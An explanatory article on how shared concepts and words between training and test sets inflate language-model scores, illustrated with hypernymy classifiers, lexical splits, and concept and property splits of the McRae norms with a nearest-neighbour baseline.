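# Concept overlap between training and test data, and how to test whether a language model generalises

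## How shared concepts can raise a test score

A language model is a program that learns from text to predict the next word, and people can also use it for other tasks, such as answering questions. Researchers measure what it has learned with questions they kept out of its training. A concept is a category, such as peach, mammal or football club, and a property is something true or false of a concept, such as "grows on trees". Concept overlap means that the training and test data share the same concepts, or have concepts so similar that an answer for one serves for the other. A model can then get test questions right by reusing particular training answers, so a high score is weak evidence of how it would do on concepts unlike those in training. Many of the cleanest experiments on concept overlap used small models from 2015 to 2022. They show how overlap can raise a score, but they don't measure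 what the far stronger models of late 2026 can do.

### Training, testing and the usual inference

Developers first pretrain a language model, which means giving it general training on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a task, such as several thousand questions with their answers. Those examples form the training set. The model is scored on its answers to a test set, a separate collection kept out of training. A benchmark is a standard test of this kind that many groups use to compare their models. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, "anything goes on the training set," and models are ranked on the test set.

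The textbook chapter *Generalization*, from Dive into Deep Learning, uses two students to explain why test data is kept separate from training data. Ellie prepares for an exam by memorising the answers to previous years' papers. Irene has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, and gets about 90% right on any paper. If the examiners reuse old questions, Ellie scores 100% and beats Irene. If the questions are new, Irene may still get 90%, while Ellie has no memorised answers to use. Researchers hold out a test set so that they can test a model on examples it was not trained on.

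The statistics behind this are simple. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, start from the average error on the n items of the test set:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to item i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty, in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. This average estimates the expected error, which is the average penalty over an unlimited number of new items from the same source. The estimate is sound if the test items are independent of the model (so nobody trained on them), are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough. With 1,000 items and a model that gets 80% right, the random choice of items typically moves the score by a little over one percentage point.

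But the estimate covers only new items from the same source. Suppose a quiz writer produces 10,000 questions about 200 common animals, and a researcher randomly splits them into training and test sets. Nearly all 200 animals will appear in both sets. The score is a fair estimate of how the model would do on the writer's next question about those animals. Readers usually also take it as a sign that the model has learned, for example, which animals can fly, and would be right about an animal outside the 200. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that the three conditions are not enough to support these wider claims, and that researchers have to state the further assumptions and find evidence for them. One such assumption is that the model had no easier way to get the right answers. Concept overlap is easier to miss than training on a copy of a test item, because copying plainly breaks the first condition,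 while overlap need not break any of the three.

### A robin and a sparrow

A confound is a second factor that varies with the one under study and could produce the same result by itself. Psychologists who test animals have long had to deal with confounds. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) describes how they consider an animal's previous training and its familiarity with the set-up, and rule out other ways it could have solved the task, before they credit it with a skill.

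Take a model whose fine-tuning examples include the facts that a robin can fly, that a trout cannot and that a mouse cannot. The test asks whether a sparrow can fly. One model has learned something about flight, roughly that it takes wings big enough for the animal's weight, and answers yes. Another has learned nothing about flight. It has only a measure of which animals are alike, by which the sparrow comes out closest to the robin, and it gives the robin's answer. Both get the mark. Other animals would have told the two models apart:

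| Test concept | Most similar training concept | Borrowed answer to "can it fly?" | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | robin | yes | yes |
| salmon | trout | no | no |
| penguin | robin | yes | no |
| bat | mouse | no | yes |

The model that copies answers scores 100% on a test made up of sparrows and salmon, but 80% if 20 of every 100 items resemble the penguin and the bat. It has no understanding of flight in either case. The scores differ only because the test writer chose a different mix of animals.

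The borrowing model has a memorised association, which is a learned link from particular words or concepts to an answer. It works only where the same or very similar words or concepts recur. The other model has transferable conceptual knowledge, which is knowledge of a property, relation or method that still gives right answers for concepts and questions unlike those in training. Real models can have some of each.

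### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A model can treat two birds as similar without any facts about birds, because words for similar things appear near similar words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of "ongchoi", a word few English speakers know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, and has read the same about spinach and chard, will guess that it is a leafy green. A program can make the same guess by counting neighbouring words.

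An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, sentence or question as a point in space, so that items with similar meanings lie close together. In the simplest version, the numbers count how often a word occurs near other words. In Jurafsky and Martin's counts from Wikipedia, "cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times, near "sugar" 25 times, near "data" 8 times and near "computer" twice. For "strawberry" the counts are 60, 19, 0 and 0, and for "digital" they are 5, 4, 1,683 and 1,670. Modern embeddings are shorter lists that a program learns from text. Their individual numbers have no such plain meaning, but the lists are compared in the same way.

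The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths removes the effect of one word being more common than the other. For lists of counts the result runs from 0 (no shared neighbours) to 1 (the same proportions throughout). On the four counts above, cherry and strawberry come to 0.97, and cherry and digital to 0.02.

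This closeness helps a program that judges whether a film review is favourable to handle a word absent from its training examples, as long as those examples include words of similar meaning. It also leads a model to apply its answer about robins to sparrows, and to penguins, for which the answer may be wrong. Closeness has no fixed relation to any one property, and two questions can be close because they share a topic, even if neither reveals the other's answer. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found this for programming problems in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*.

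### Kinds of overlap, from narrowest to widest

Training and test data can have a whole question in common or merely a way of asking. The items below are invented.

| What the sets share | Training item | Test item | What would do in place of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Can a robin fly? Yes. | Can a robin fly? | Looking up the stored answer |
| Near-duplicate | Are robins able to fly? Yes. | Can a robin fly? | Matching the question to its paraphrase |
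| Same answer | Which bird appeared on the coins of ancient Athens? The owl. | Which bird hunts mice at night? | Choosing among the few birds that were answers in training |
| Same concept | Does a robin have feathers? Yes. Does a robin lay eggs? Yes. | Does a robin have a beak? | Saying yes to any question about robins |
| Same property | Can an eagle fly? Yes. Can a bee fly? Yes. | Can a bat fly? | Saying yes to any question about flying |
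| Same task format | Which is a metal? (A) oak (B) iron. B. | Which is a mammal? (A) trout (B) whale | Replying with a single letter, and preferring the letter that was right more often |

A near-duplicate is a training example that differs from a test item but gives away its answer or solution. Some differ by only a word or two. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, quote a pair from a benchmark in which one question is "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" and the other has "the movie" in place of "pink floyd". Other near-duplicates, called semantic duplicates, are worded differently from the test item but have the same content or solution. For programming and logic problems, Spiesberger and colleagues count a training problem as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem.

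Overlap also helps when only the answer recurs, though less obviously. A model that can produce only answers from its training set is in effect taking a multiple-choice exam. If only 40 birds occurred as answers in training, a blind guess at "which bird" is right one time in 40, and a cue such as "at night" narrows the options much further. Such a model cannot correctly answer a question whose answer never occurred in training.

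In the table, robin and sparrow count as the same concept because concept overlap includes close relatives, and they also share the property "can it fly?". Items that match on both concept and property are the easiest for a model to get right by reusing what it learned in training. When only the property matches, the model has less to reuse. It needs some way to tell the bat from the many other animals that cannot fly, unless nearly all the animals in the test can.

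Overlap in format is the broadest kind and by far the hardest to object to, because developers train models on questions and answers to make them good at answering questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, don't treat this as malpractice, but they show that it distorts comparisons between models. If two models know the same amount about mammals, the one with more practice at multiple-choice questions will score higher on a multiple-choice test about mammals.

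### Three routes to an unearned right answer

Shared concepts can raise a score most directly when the model recognises the question. The model stores a training question with its answer, matches the test question to it, and repeats the answer. The match is usually trivial, but it can take skill with language. Lewis and colleagues found a test question that asked which North Sea island St Aidan and St Cuthbert both lived on, and a training question that asked for the English island where Aidan founded a monastery and which shared its name with a 1970s folk-rock band. A model that links the two has understood a fair amount of English, but it still got the answer from a stored copy. On a yes/no test where 30 of 100 items have near-duplicates in the training data, a model that recognises those 30 and guesses the rest at random will average 65%, compared with 50% from guessing alone.

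A model can reuse the answer for a similar concept without having stored a copy of the question, as in the sparrow example. In cruder cases, only the words are similar. *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical model trained on "Who had more field goals Vikings or Colts?", with the answer "Colts". If the model is later asked which team was winning after the first quarter, and is given a match report that mentions the Colts, it may answer "Colts" without having understood the question or the report.

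A model can also score well by favouring answers that were frequent in training, regardless of the concept. If 70% of the training answers are "yes", a random split will leave about 70% "yes" in the test set too, so a model that always answers yes will score about 70%. A model can also use the most frequent answer for each property. If 90% of the training animals can fly and 80% cannot swim, answering yes to every question about flying and no to every question about swimming will score about 85% on a test with equal numbers of each, without the model having to distinguish between animals.

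All these routes can also lower a score, although most of the worry concerns scores that are too high. A training example that closely resembles a test item but has a different answer makes the model more likely to get that item wrong. Hartill and colleagues point to a case where removing such examples from training improved results.

### Memorising and generalising together

The same model can both memorise and generalise. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (Elangovan, He and Verspoor, 2021) describes memorising, at the extreme, as using a lookup table that gives answers only for exact matches, and generalising as coping with departures from the table. English verbs are the standard illustration of a model doing both, and *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) uses them. A model can form "jumped"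 from "jump" by rule and also store "went" as the past of "go", which no rule supplies.

Some facts don't follow from any rule. Nothing about France implies that its capital is Paris. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the example of birthdays. No pattern connects a person's name to a date, so a model that lacks the date in its training data can only guess or decline to answer. Models should memorise such facts, provided they stay true. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) compares the capital of France with the name of the president of the United States, which a model can memorise correctly and then get wrong after an election. Test designers have to decide beforehand whether a test should reward memory or generalisation.

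Memorising can even help a model generalise. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) defines memorisation without looking inside the model. A learning method memorises the answer to an example if the model gives that answer after training with the example, but would be unlikely to give it after training without it. By that definition, a model may have to memorise rare cases to do well on new rare cases, because the training data may contain only one similar example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorised rare cases can help with new combinations.

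All this makes a single right answer hard to interpret. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, note that even word-for-word reproduction of a training sentence does not prove memorisation, since general regularities may be enough to predict the sentence. They describe the boundary between memorisation and generalisation as gradual. The useful question is therefore whether a given set of right answers could have come from memorised associations alone.

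### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of test items that a model gets right. It needs to be compared with the score from random guessing, which is 50% on yes/no questions and 25% on questions with four options, and with the score from always giving the most common answer.

That last comparison matters most when one answer is rare. If 10 of 100 animals can fly, a model that always says no has an accuracy of 90% and has not found a single flier. F1 is a measure designed for such cases. It combines precision, the share of the model's yes answers that are right, with recall, the share of the true yes cases that the model finds:

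F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model that always answers no has an F1 of 0 because it finds no positive cases. A model that answers yes for 12 animals, 8 of them correctly, has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.80, an F1 of 0.73 and an accuracy of 94%. F1 and accuracy can move in opposite directions. On one benchmark that Elangovan and colleagues examined, F1 was higher and accuracy lower for the test items most similar to the training data. For questions with a written answer, researchers compute F1 over words. If the right answer is "house sparrow" and the model outputs "sparrow", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, whereas the exact-match score would be 0.

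Papers also report gains either in percentage points or as relative increases. A rise from 40% to 50% is 10 percentage points, or a relative increase of 25%. Hartill and colleagues report one improvement as 9.0%, where the score rose from 41.7 to 45.5, a gain of 3.8 points.

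## Deciding what training and test data must not share

Before dividing the data, researchers have to state exactly what they claim the model has learned, because that determines what the training and test sets must not share. For the quiz writer's questions about 200 animals, a random split without near-duplicates is enough if the claim concerns only those animals. A claim about animals in general requires test animals that never occur in training, and a claim about any property requires new properties as well. The examples in the table are invented.

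| Claim about the model | What to keep out of training | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can answer questions about facts that fine-tuning did not supply | The question and answer pair, in any wording | Which river runs through Paris? The Seine. | Which river runs through Vienna? |
| It can recognise a relation between two words | The words of every test pair | Is a dog a kind of animal? Yes. | Is an oak a kind of tree? |
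| It can judge a property it had no training examples of | The property | Can a robin fly? Yes. | Is a robin warm-blooded? |
| It has an abstraction that holds beyond one area | A whole branch of related concepts | Questions about birds, fish and insects | The same questions about vehicles |
| It has learned a method | The type of problem | Counting the routes across a grid | Counting the ways to make up a sum from coins |

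The same method solves the grid and coin problems, even though they look different. The solver works out the smallest cases first and builds the larger ones from them.

A test can hold out too much. If a shop wants a model to file new products under 40 fixed categories, testing it on unseen categories would lower the model's score for lacking a skill the shop doesn't need. Holding out too little is harder to notice, because it produces good scores. One example comes from classifying relations between words, where researchers have scored the same classifiers with and without words shared between the training and test data.

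### Judging a pair by one of its words

Hypernymy is the relation "is a kind of". In the pair (dog, animal), "animal" is the hypernym, or broader term. Vulić, Gerz and colleagues point out in *HyperLex* (2016) that a program needs this relation to answer "Which mammal has a strong bite?", because it has to know that a jaguar is a kind of mammal and a crocodile isn't. In the usual test, the program receives a pair (x, y) and answers yes if x is a kind of y.

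Around 2015, many researchers tackled this with a small classifier that takes the embeddings of x and y, joined end to end, and learns a weight for each number. Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, write out what a linear classifier of this sort computes:

score(x, y) = a · x + b · y

Here a and b are the two halves of the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. The classifier answers yes if the score is above some threshold. One part of the score depends only on x and the other only on y, so the score doesn't compare the two words.

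For example, the classifier should accept (dog, animal) and (sofa, furniture), and reject (dog, furniture) and (sofa, animal). But the scores of the two right pairs have the same sum as the scores of the two wrong pairs, a · dog + a · sofa + b · animal + b · furniture. If both right pairs score above the threshold, at least one wrong pair must too. No choice of weights avoids this, so more training data won't help. Roller and Erk note that a classifier that uses the difference between the two embeddings has the same flaw.

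Such a classifier can still score well because the same few broad words are the right answer in many pairs. Suppose the training set contains (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal), all marked yes. The classifier can learn to accept any pair that ends in "animal", and after a random split this will work for many test pairs. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, named this lexical memorisation. They tested both ways of combining the embeddings on five data sets and concluded that the classifiers had learned which words are typical hypernyms, not how the two words relate.

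Scores for individual pairs make the effect easy to see. Vulić and colleagues had people rate, from 0 to 10, how far x is a kind of y for 2,616 pairs, and then trained linear regressions on embeddings to predict the ratings. These are some of the results for the plainest regression:

| Pair (x, y) | People's rating | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (mammal, animal) | 10.0 | 7.14 |
| (plant, animal) | 0.13 | 6.95 |
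| (rib, animal) | 0.35 | 6.94 |
| (animal, mammal) | 1.25 | 6.61 |
| (fungus, plant) | 4.75 | 7.94 |
| (foot, plant) | 0.42 | 7.86 |
| (reader, person) | 7.43 | 7.47 |

For the three pairs that end in "animal", people's ratings span almost the whole scale, while the predictions differ by 0.20. The prediction for (reader, person) is nearly perfect, but a model that used only the word "person" could have produced it.

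Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, tested for the effect directly. They took true pairs from a data set and replaced the broader term in each with one from another true pair, producing 139 false pairs such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon). Their best trained classifier classified 121 of these as true. Its average precision, which is 1 when all the true pairs rank above the false ones, fell from 0.995 to 0.575 when these pairs were added to the test. The average precision of a formula that needs no training and compares the contexts in which the two words occur rose from 0.818 to 0.882.

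### Building a lexical split

A lexical split is meant to stop a model from benefiting from words that appeared in its training data. Researchers assign each word, rather than each word pair, to either a training group or a test group. A pair goes into the training set if both its words are in the training group, and into the test set if both are in the test group. Researchers discard pairs with one word in each group.

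Splitting the words this way discards a large share of the pairs. If a share p of the words goes into the training group and pairs link words at random, then about p² of the pairs end up in training, (1 − p)² in the test, and 2p(1 − p) in neither. Dividing the words equally discards half the pairs and leaves a quarter for training. Putting three quarters of the words in the training group discards 37.5% of the pairs and leaves nine training pairs for every test pair.

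Most projects also need a third set, the validation set, on which they compare settings before the final test. Levy and colleagues took theirs from the training data, so it shared words with training. In *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016) pointed out that settings that encourage lexical memorisation do well on such a validation set, so the researcher picks them, and the model then does worse than it could have on a test with new words. Shwartz and colleagues therefore gave the validation set its own vocabulary. This meant discarding still more pairs, and their data set shrank from 70,679 pairs to 28,295.

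| Lexical split | Intended ratio (training/test/validation) | Pairs kept, by the arithmetic | Pairs actually kept | Training pairs as a share of the full data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | 50/50, validation taken from training | 50% | about 50% | about 25% |
| Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan | 70/25/5 | 41% | 40% | 29% |
| Vulić and colleagues | 70/25/5 | 41% | 57% | 43% |
| Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg | 90/10 | 63% | about 70% | about 63% |

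Some of the waste is avoidable. *RankAlign* (2025), which applies a lexical split to large language models, treats the words as points in a network and the pairs as lines between them, and uses a standard algorithm to find a division that cuts few lines. It kept 3,095 of about 4,000 pairs. (A large language model has met nearly all these words in pretraining, so the split separates the test only from the fine-tuning data.)

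Another way is to train many times. Roller and Erk divided the x words into 20 groups, called folds. For each fold, they tested on every pair whose x was in it and trained on all the pairs that shared no word with those test pairs, so every pair was tested exactly once. They had found that a single fixed split discards about half the data and that its scores vary considerably with the random choice of words. Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018), in *Instantiation*, used 83 smaller folds, because a small fold excludes fewer pairs from training. They kept 90% of the training data on average, but this required 83 training runs.

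### Reading a drop in the score

Scores usually fall when researchers move from a random to a lexical split. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan ran several methods on both versions of their data set, where one pair in five was a true case of hypernymy:

| Method | F1, random split | F1, lexical split | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on joined embeddings | 0.746 | 0.637 | 0.109 |
| Network that reads the phrases linking x and y in Wikipedia | 0.761 | 0.660 | 0.101 |
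| Both combined | 0.901 | 0.700 | 0.201 |
| Formula comparing how general the two words' contexts are | 0.589 | 0.464 | 0.125 |

Lexical memorisation cannot explain the whole fall. The formula in the last row learns nothing from the training pairs and uses the validation set only to choose its threshold and the number of contexts to count, yet its score fell more than that of the classifier on joined embeddings. Other possible causes include a harder mix of test pairs and a threshold chosen on fewer examples. A lexical split does change the mix. In *HyperLex*, verbs make up 17.3% of the test pairs under the random split and 26.4% under the lexical one. Scoring an untrained method on both test sets is an easy way to see how much the difficulty has changed.

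Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan instead attribute their own network's drop in performance under the lexical split to its becoming too general, which is nearly the opposite of memorising. Under the random split, it had learned specific phrases, such as "X is a Y published", which works for magazines. Under the lexical split, it learned only the general "X is Y", which also matches sentences like "chocolate is a big problem".

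The size of the fall also depends on the information the model is given about the new words. *Term Definitions Help Hypernymy Detection* (2018) gave its models each word's definition along with its embedding. Their scores mostly differed by 2% to 3% between the two splits, while a comparison model's score fell by 11.5%.

Gupta and colleagues' folds give cleaner evidence of memorisation, because they left out so little training data. The study tested a relation close to hypernymy, between a named individual and its category, as in Marie Curie and scientist. In one version of the test, the wrong pairs were plausible, such as George Washington and astronomer. The network's F1 was 0.83 with shared words left in the training data and 0.69 with them removed. Half the pairs in this test were right, so labelling every pair as right would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Nearly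 all of the network's advantage over that baseline therefore depended on words it had seen in training. In another version, the wrong pairs were made by reversing right ones, as in (city, Mumbai). Removing the shared words then lowered F1 by only 0.02, since telling a name from a category takes no knowledge of the particular pair.

### The dispute over realism

*Relational Word Embeddings* (2019) treats the lexical split as the reliable setting for measuring generalisation. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan disagree, although they published one of the best-known lexical splits. They argue that when a model is given a new pair in ordinary use, one or both words have already appeared in its training data. For example, someone adding species to a database will file thousands of new names under "animal". It is then useful to learn that "animal" is often a right answer, and a test that removes this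 information underestimates the model. They suspect that pairs of two unknown words are too rare in practice to justify training for them.

This argument is about how people use such models, and it is a good one for many uses. Under the strict split in Gupta and colleagues' procedure, if "scientist" is in a test fold, the network trains on no scientists, so it cannot learn from Einstein and then recognise Mendel. Many people would count that as legitimate generalisation. But the argument supports the random split only when the pairs in use resemble the pairs in the data set. The 0.901 in the table is a poor guide to performance in a program that searches ordinary text for candidates and finds many pairs like (rifle, animal), where having learned that "animal" is usually right leads to errors.

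Vulić and colleagues accept the point about ordinary use but still supply both splits, because each can reveal differences between models that the other doesn't. In their own results, for example, every regression trained on the random split did better than the cosine similarity of the two words, but almost none of the plain regressions did so on the lexical split.

The other challenge is to the size of the effect. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg repeated the comparison on four data sets with the 90/10 split, and the trained classifiers did not get dramatically worse. They suggest that Levy and colleagues saw large falls because their training sets were so small. This is plausible because the table of splits shows that about 63% of all pairs were available for training with the 90/10 split, but only about 25% with the split Levy and colleagues used. To separate the effect of training-set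 size from that of lexical overlap, a researcher can cut the random split's training set to the size of the lexical one before comparing scores.

The small fall is good evidence that the classifiers don't depend on a stored list of words, but it doesn't show that they learned the relation, and Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg don't claim that it does. They point out that "device" was in one training set and "appliance" in the matching test set. The two words have similar embeddings and both are typical hypernyms, so a classifier that has learned to accept the first will accept the second. Roller and Erk had found much the same when they looked inside a trained classifier. They searched for the words closest to b, the weights for the broader term, and very few came from the training data. When they searched for the closest contexts, they found phrases like "animals such as cats". The classifier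 had learned to pick out words that tend to come before "such as". This carries over to new words, but the classifier still uses only y, so it would accept (sofa, animal) even if "animal" had never occurred in training.

A lexical split removes shared words but leaves similar concepts on both sides, so some researchers split by concept or by branch of a hierarchy. *RankAlign* partly does this. Its data set has only 44 broader terms, and in one setting it reserves ten of them for the test, including "tool", "kitchen tool" and "garden tool", after checking that the ten overlapped little in meaning with the training terms.

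Even complete separation would not show whether a model compares the two words, because some words look like typical hypernyms even to a model that has not seen them in training. The test also needs pairs in which y alone does not reveal the answer, so "animal" should occur as often in wrong pairs as in right ones. The swapped pairs meet this need, and they can also be used in training. In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) added two sorts of wrong pair to the training data for several relations: true pairs in reverse order, and true pairs with the second word replaced by another from the same relation. Their classifier, unlike a linear one, can take account of how the two words combine.

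With random word pairs mixed into the test, precision for the whole-part relation rose from 0.13 to 0.95, and recall fell from 0.96 to 0.84. For collective nouns, such as (herd, horses), precision rose from 0.43 to 0.97, but recall fell from 0.74 to 0.41. Vylomova and colleagues then repeated the test with no words shared between the training and test data. As they added more random pairs, the ordinary classifier's precision dropped quickly. The classifier trained on wrong pairs kept nearly the same precision but missed many more of the true pairs.

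## Splitting by concept and by property, with a nearest-neighbour check

A lexical split still leaves similar concepts, such as couch and sofa, in both the training and test data. The best-documented case of this problem comes from a test of everyday knowledge on which a language model outscored a person.

### A score above the human one

Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, studied how much language models learn about physical objects from text. They built on the McRae norms, a psychology data set in which people listed the properties of several hundred concepts. Their version has 514 concepts and 50 properties, such as "is edible", "requires electricity" and "is eaten in summer". People who list properties leave out many true ones, so Forbes and colleagues paid workers to judge each of the 25,700 concept-property pairs three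 times.

They put 411 of the concepts in the training set and the other 103 in the test set, with all 50 properties in both. They wrote each pair as a sentence, such as "An accordion is squishy", and fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether each sentence was true. BERT scored an F1 of 74 (out of 100, like all the F1 scores below), and a human expert scored 67.

The human score is a rough estimate because the expert judged a random sample of only 50 test pairs. About 18% of all pairs are true, so the expert's F1 depended on roughly nine true cases. Forbes and colleagues also averaged F1 over the properties, which gave rare properties the same weight as common ones. The expert led 80 to 67 on that measure, but the expert's score there is even less reliable because the sample had only 50 pairs for 50 properties.

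Forbes and colleagues did not conclude that BERT understood objects. In another test, they gave it an action and a property without naming the object, for example to see whether it linked plugging something in with needing electricity. BERT therefore could not rely on what it had learned about similar objects. Averaged over properties, its F1 was 25, compared with 26 for random guessing and 67 for the expert.

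Gajbhiye, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2022), in *Modelling Commonsense Properties using Pre-Trained Bi-Encoders*, objected to the 74 itself. One test question is whether peaches are eaten in summer, and the training data states that apples, bananas, oranges and pears all are. A model can therefore answer correctly by treating a peach like those fruits, without knowing when people eat peaches. Forbes and colleagues had reduced such overlap by merging many bird species into "bird", but plenty remained. Their training set also includes nectarine and plum, and it has "bike" and "couch" where the test set has "bicycle" and "sofa".

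### Three ways to cut the grid

The data form a grid with a row for each concept and a column for each property. A concept split holds out whole rows, and a property split holds out whole columns. A double split does both and tests only on the cells where a held-out row crosses a held-out column. In the grid below, peach is the held-out concept and "is eaten in summer" is the held-out property. Each cell shows its use in the concept, property and double splits, in that order.

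| | has a peel | is sharp | is eaten in summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | train / train / train | train / train / train | train / test / unused |
| hammer | train / train / train | train / train / train | train / test / unused |
| peach | test / train / unused | test / train / unused | test / test / test |

Under the concept split, a model can learn from the apple's entry in the summer column. Under the property split, it trains on no entries in that column, but it does train on the rest of the peach's row. The double split removes both the column and the row from the training data.

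Gajbhiye and colleagues kept the original division of concepts for the concept split. For the property split, they divided the 50 properties into five groups and held out one group at a time. For the double split, they divided the concepts and the properties into three groups each, which gives nine combinations to test. Each time, the model trained on four ninths of the concept-property pairs, about 11,400, and another four ninths went unused. The concept and property splits both leave about 20,550 pairs for training, so the amount of training data cannot explain a difference between them. The smaller training set could explain some of the further fall under the double split.

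Their model is a bi-encoder, which means that one copy of BERT turns the concept into an embedding and another copy does the same for the property. The model then estimates the probability that concept c has property p:

P(c has p) = σ(concept embedding · property embedding)

The dot combines the two lists into one number, as in the linear classifier for hypernymy, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Forbes and colleagues had written their sentences partly by hand, which made their method hard to apply to new properties. The table below therefore shows drops for a different design from the one that scored 74.

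Gajbhiye and colleagues also gave some models extra pretraining on concepts and properties before fine-tuning. One source of pretraining data was 100,000 short generic sentences, such as "Bananas are an important food staple in the tropics". They repeated all the experiments on the CSLB norms, a similar collection with 638 concepts and 3,350 properties.

| F1 | McRae, concepts held out | McRae, properties held out | McRae, both | CSLB, concepts held out | CSLB, properties held out | CSLB, both |
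|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 26.0 | 26.5 | 26.0 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Always yes | 30.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| BERT-base | 77.7 | 30.7 | 25.2 | 51.8 | 34.1 | 22.4 |
| BERT-base, extra pretraining on generic sentences | 79.3 | 50.7 | 46.0 | 52.1 | 37.2 | 30.2 |
| BERT-large | 75.3 | 36.6 | 25.5 | 54.3 | 36.4 | 17.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 41.0 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 28.7 | 9.6 |
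| RoBERTa-large | 73.7 | 26.9 | 9.4 | 55.3 | 37.8 | 24.8 |

RoBERTa is a variant of BERT trained on more text. On the McRae data, BERT-base's F1 falls from 77.7 to 30.7 when the properties are new, which is close to the 30.3 that a model would score by always answering yes. When the concepts and the properties are both new, it does slightly worse than random guessing. The "always yes" score also implies that about 18% of the pairs are true, because a model that always answers yes has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of true pairs, p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p).

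Extra training on the generic sentences, which describe what things are like, raised BERT-base's score by 20 points when the properties were new but by only 1.6 points when the concepts were new. This is good evidence against using the concept split to measure knowledge about properties, because nearly all of the improvement in judging new properties would be missed.

### The nearest-neighbour baseline

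Gajbhiye and colleagues then tested directly whether similarity between concepts was enough for a high score. Their nearest-neighbour baseline learns nothing about any property. To decide whether concept c has property p, it follows these steps:

1. Look up an embedding for c and for every training concept.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between c and each training concept.
3. Pick the k training concepts with the highest similarity.
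4. Answer yes if the training data says that most of those k concepts have p, and no otherwise.

Take the pair (peach, is eaten in summer), with invented similarities to peach of 0.70 for pear, 0.62 for apple, 0.55 for banana and 0.08 for hammer. With k = 1, the method picks pear and answers yes because pears are eaten in summer. It answers the other 49 questions about peaches by copying from the pear's row too. With k = 3, it uses pear, apple and banana, and the answer is yes for all three. Copying from the nearest neighbour works for "is edible" and "requires electricity", but it would give a wrong answer for the ostrich, another test concept, if the method copied "can fly" from the crow.

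For the property split, the baseline keeps the concept and looks for similar properties. If "can swim" is new, it might predict whether a whale can swim from the whale's label for "lives in water". For the double split, it takes the k nearest concepts and the k nearest properties, and predicts the majority label among all pairings of the two.

| F1 on the McRae data | Concepts held out | Properties held out | Both |
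|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram embeddings, k = 1 | 70.8 | 25.0 | 17.5 |
| Skip-gram embeddings, k = 3 | 53.4 | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| GloVe embeddings, k = 1 | 68.8 | 20.3 | 21.7 |
| BERT-base embeddings, k = 1 | 72.0 | 28.2 | 27.0 |

Skip-gram and GloVe are older methods that give each word one fixed embedding, learned from the words that appear near it. With skip-gram embeddings and a single neighbour, the baseline scores 70.8 on the concept split, above the human estimate of 67 and within four points of the score Forbes and colleagues reported for BERT. It does no better than chance on the other two splits.

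A score that this baseline can match is no evidence that a model has learned more than which concepts are similar. This test works only if the baseline is strong. Using three neighbours lowers the baseline's score by 17 points, probably because true pairs are rare and a yes then needs two votes out of three. A researcher who had tried only k = 3 would have seen a wide and misleading gap between the baseline and BERT.

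Matching the baseline doesn't prove that a model works by similarity, since a model with perfect knowledge would also get the peach right. A model that beats the baseline by a few points may still be using similarity. The BERT-base bi-encoder scored 77.7 and the best baseline 72.0, but fine-tuning may have given BERT a better measure of similarity for these 50 properties. Pairs where copying the nearest neighbour gives a wrong answer, such as the ostrich and "can fly", are more informative, as with the robin and the penguin.

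Some researchers use the same kind of borrowing on purpose. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) describes a test of a model's embeddings in which an algorithm spreads known McRae properties from words to similar words. A high score means that the embeddings place words with shared properties close together, which is all the test is meant to measure.

### Other reasons for the fall

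The fall from 77.7 to 30.7 shows that BERT's success depended on training answers for the same properties. But similarity between concepts is only one way those answers help.

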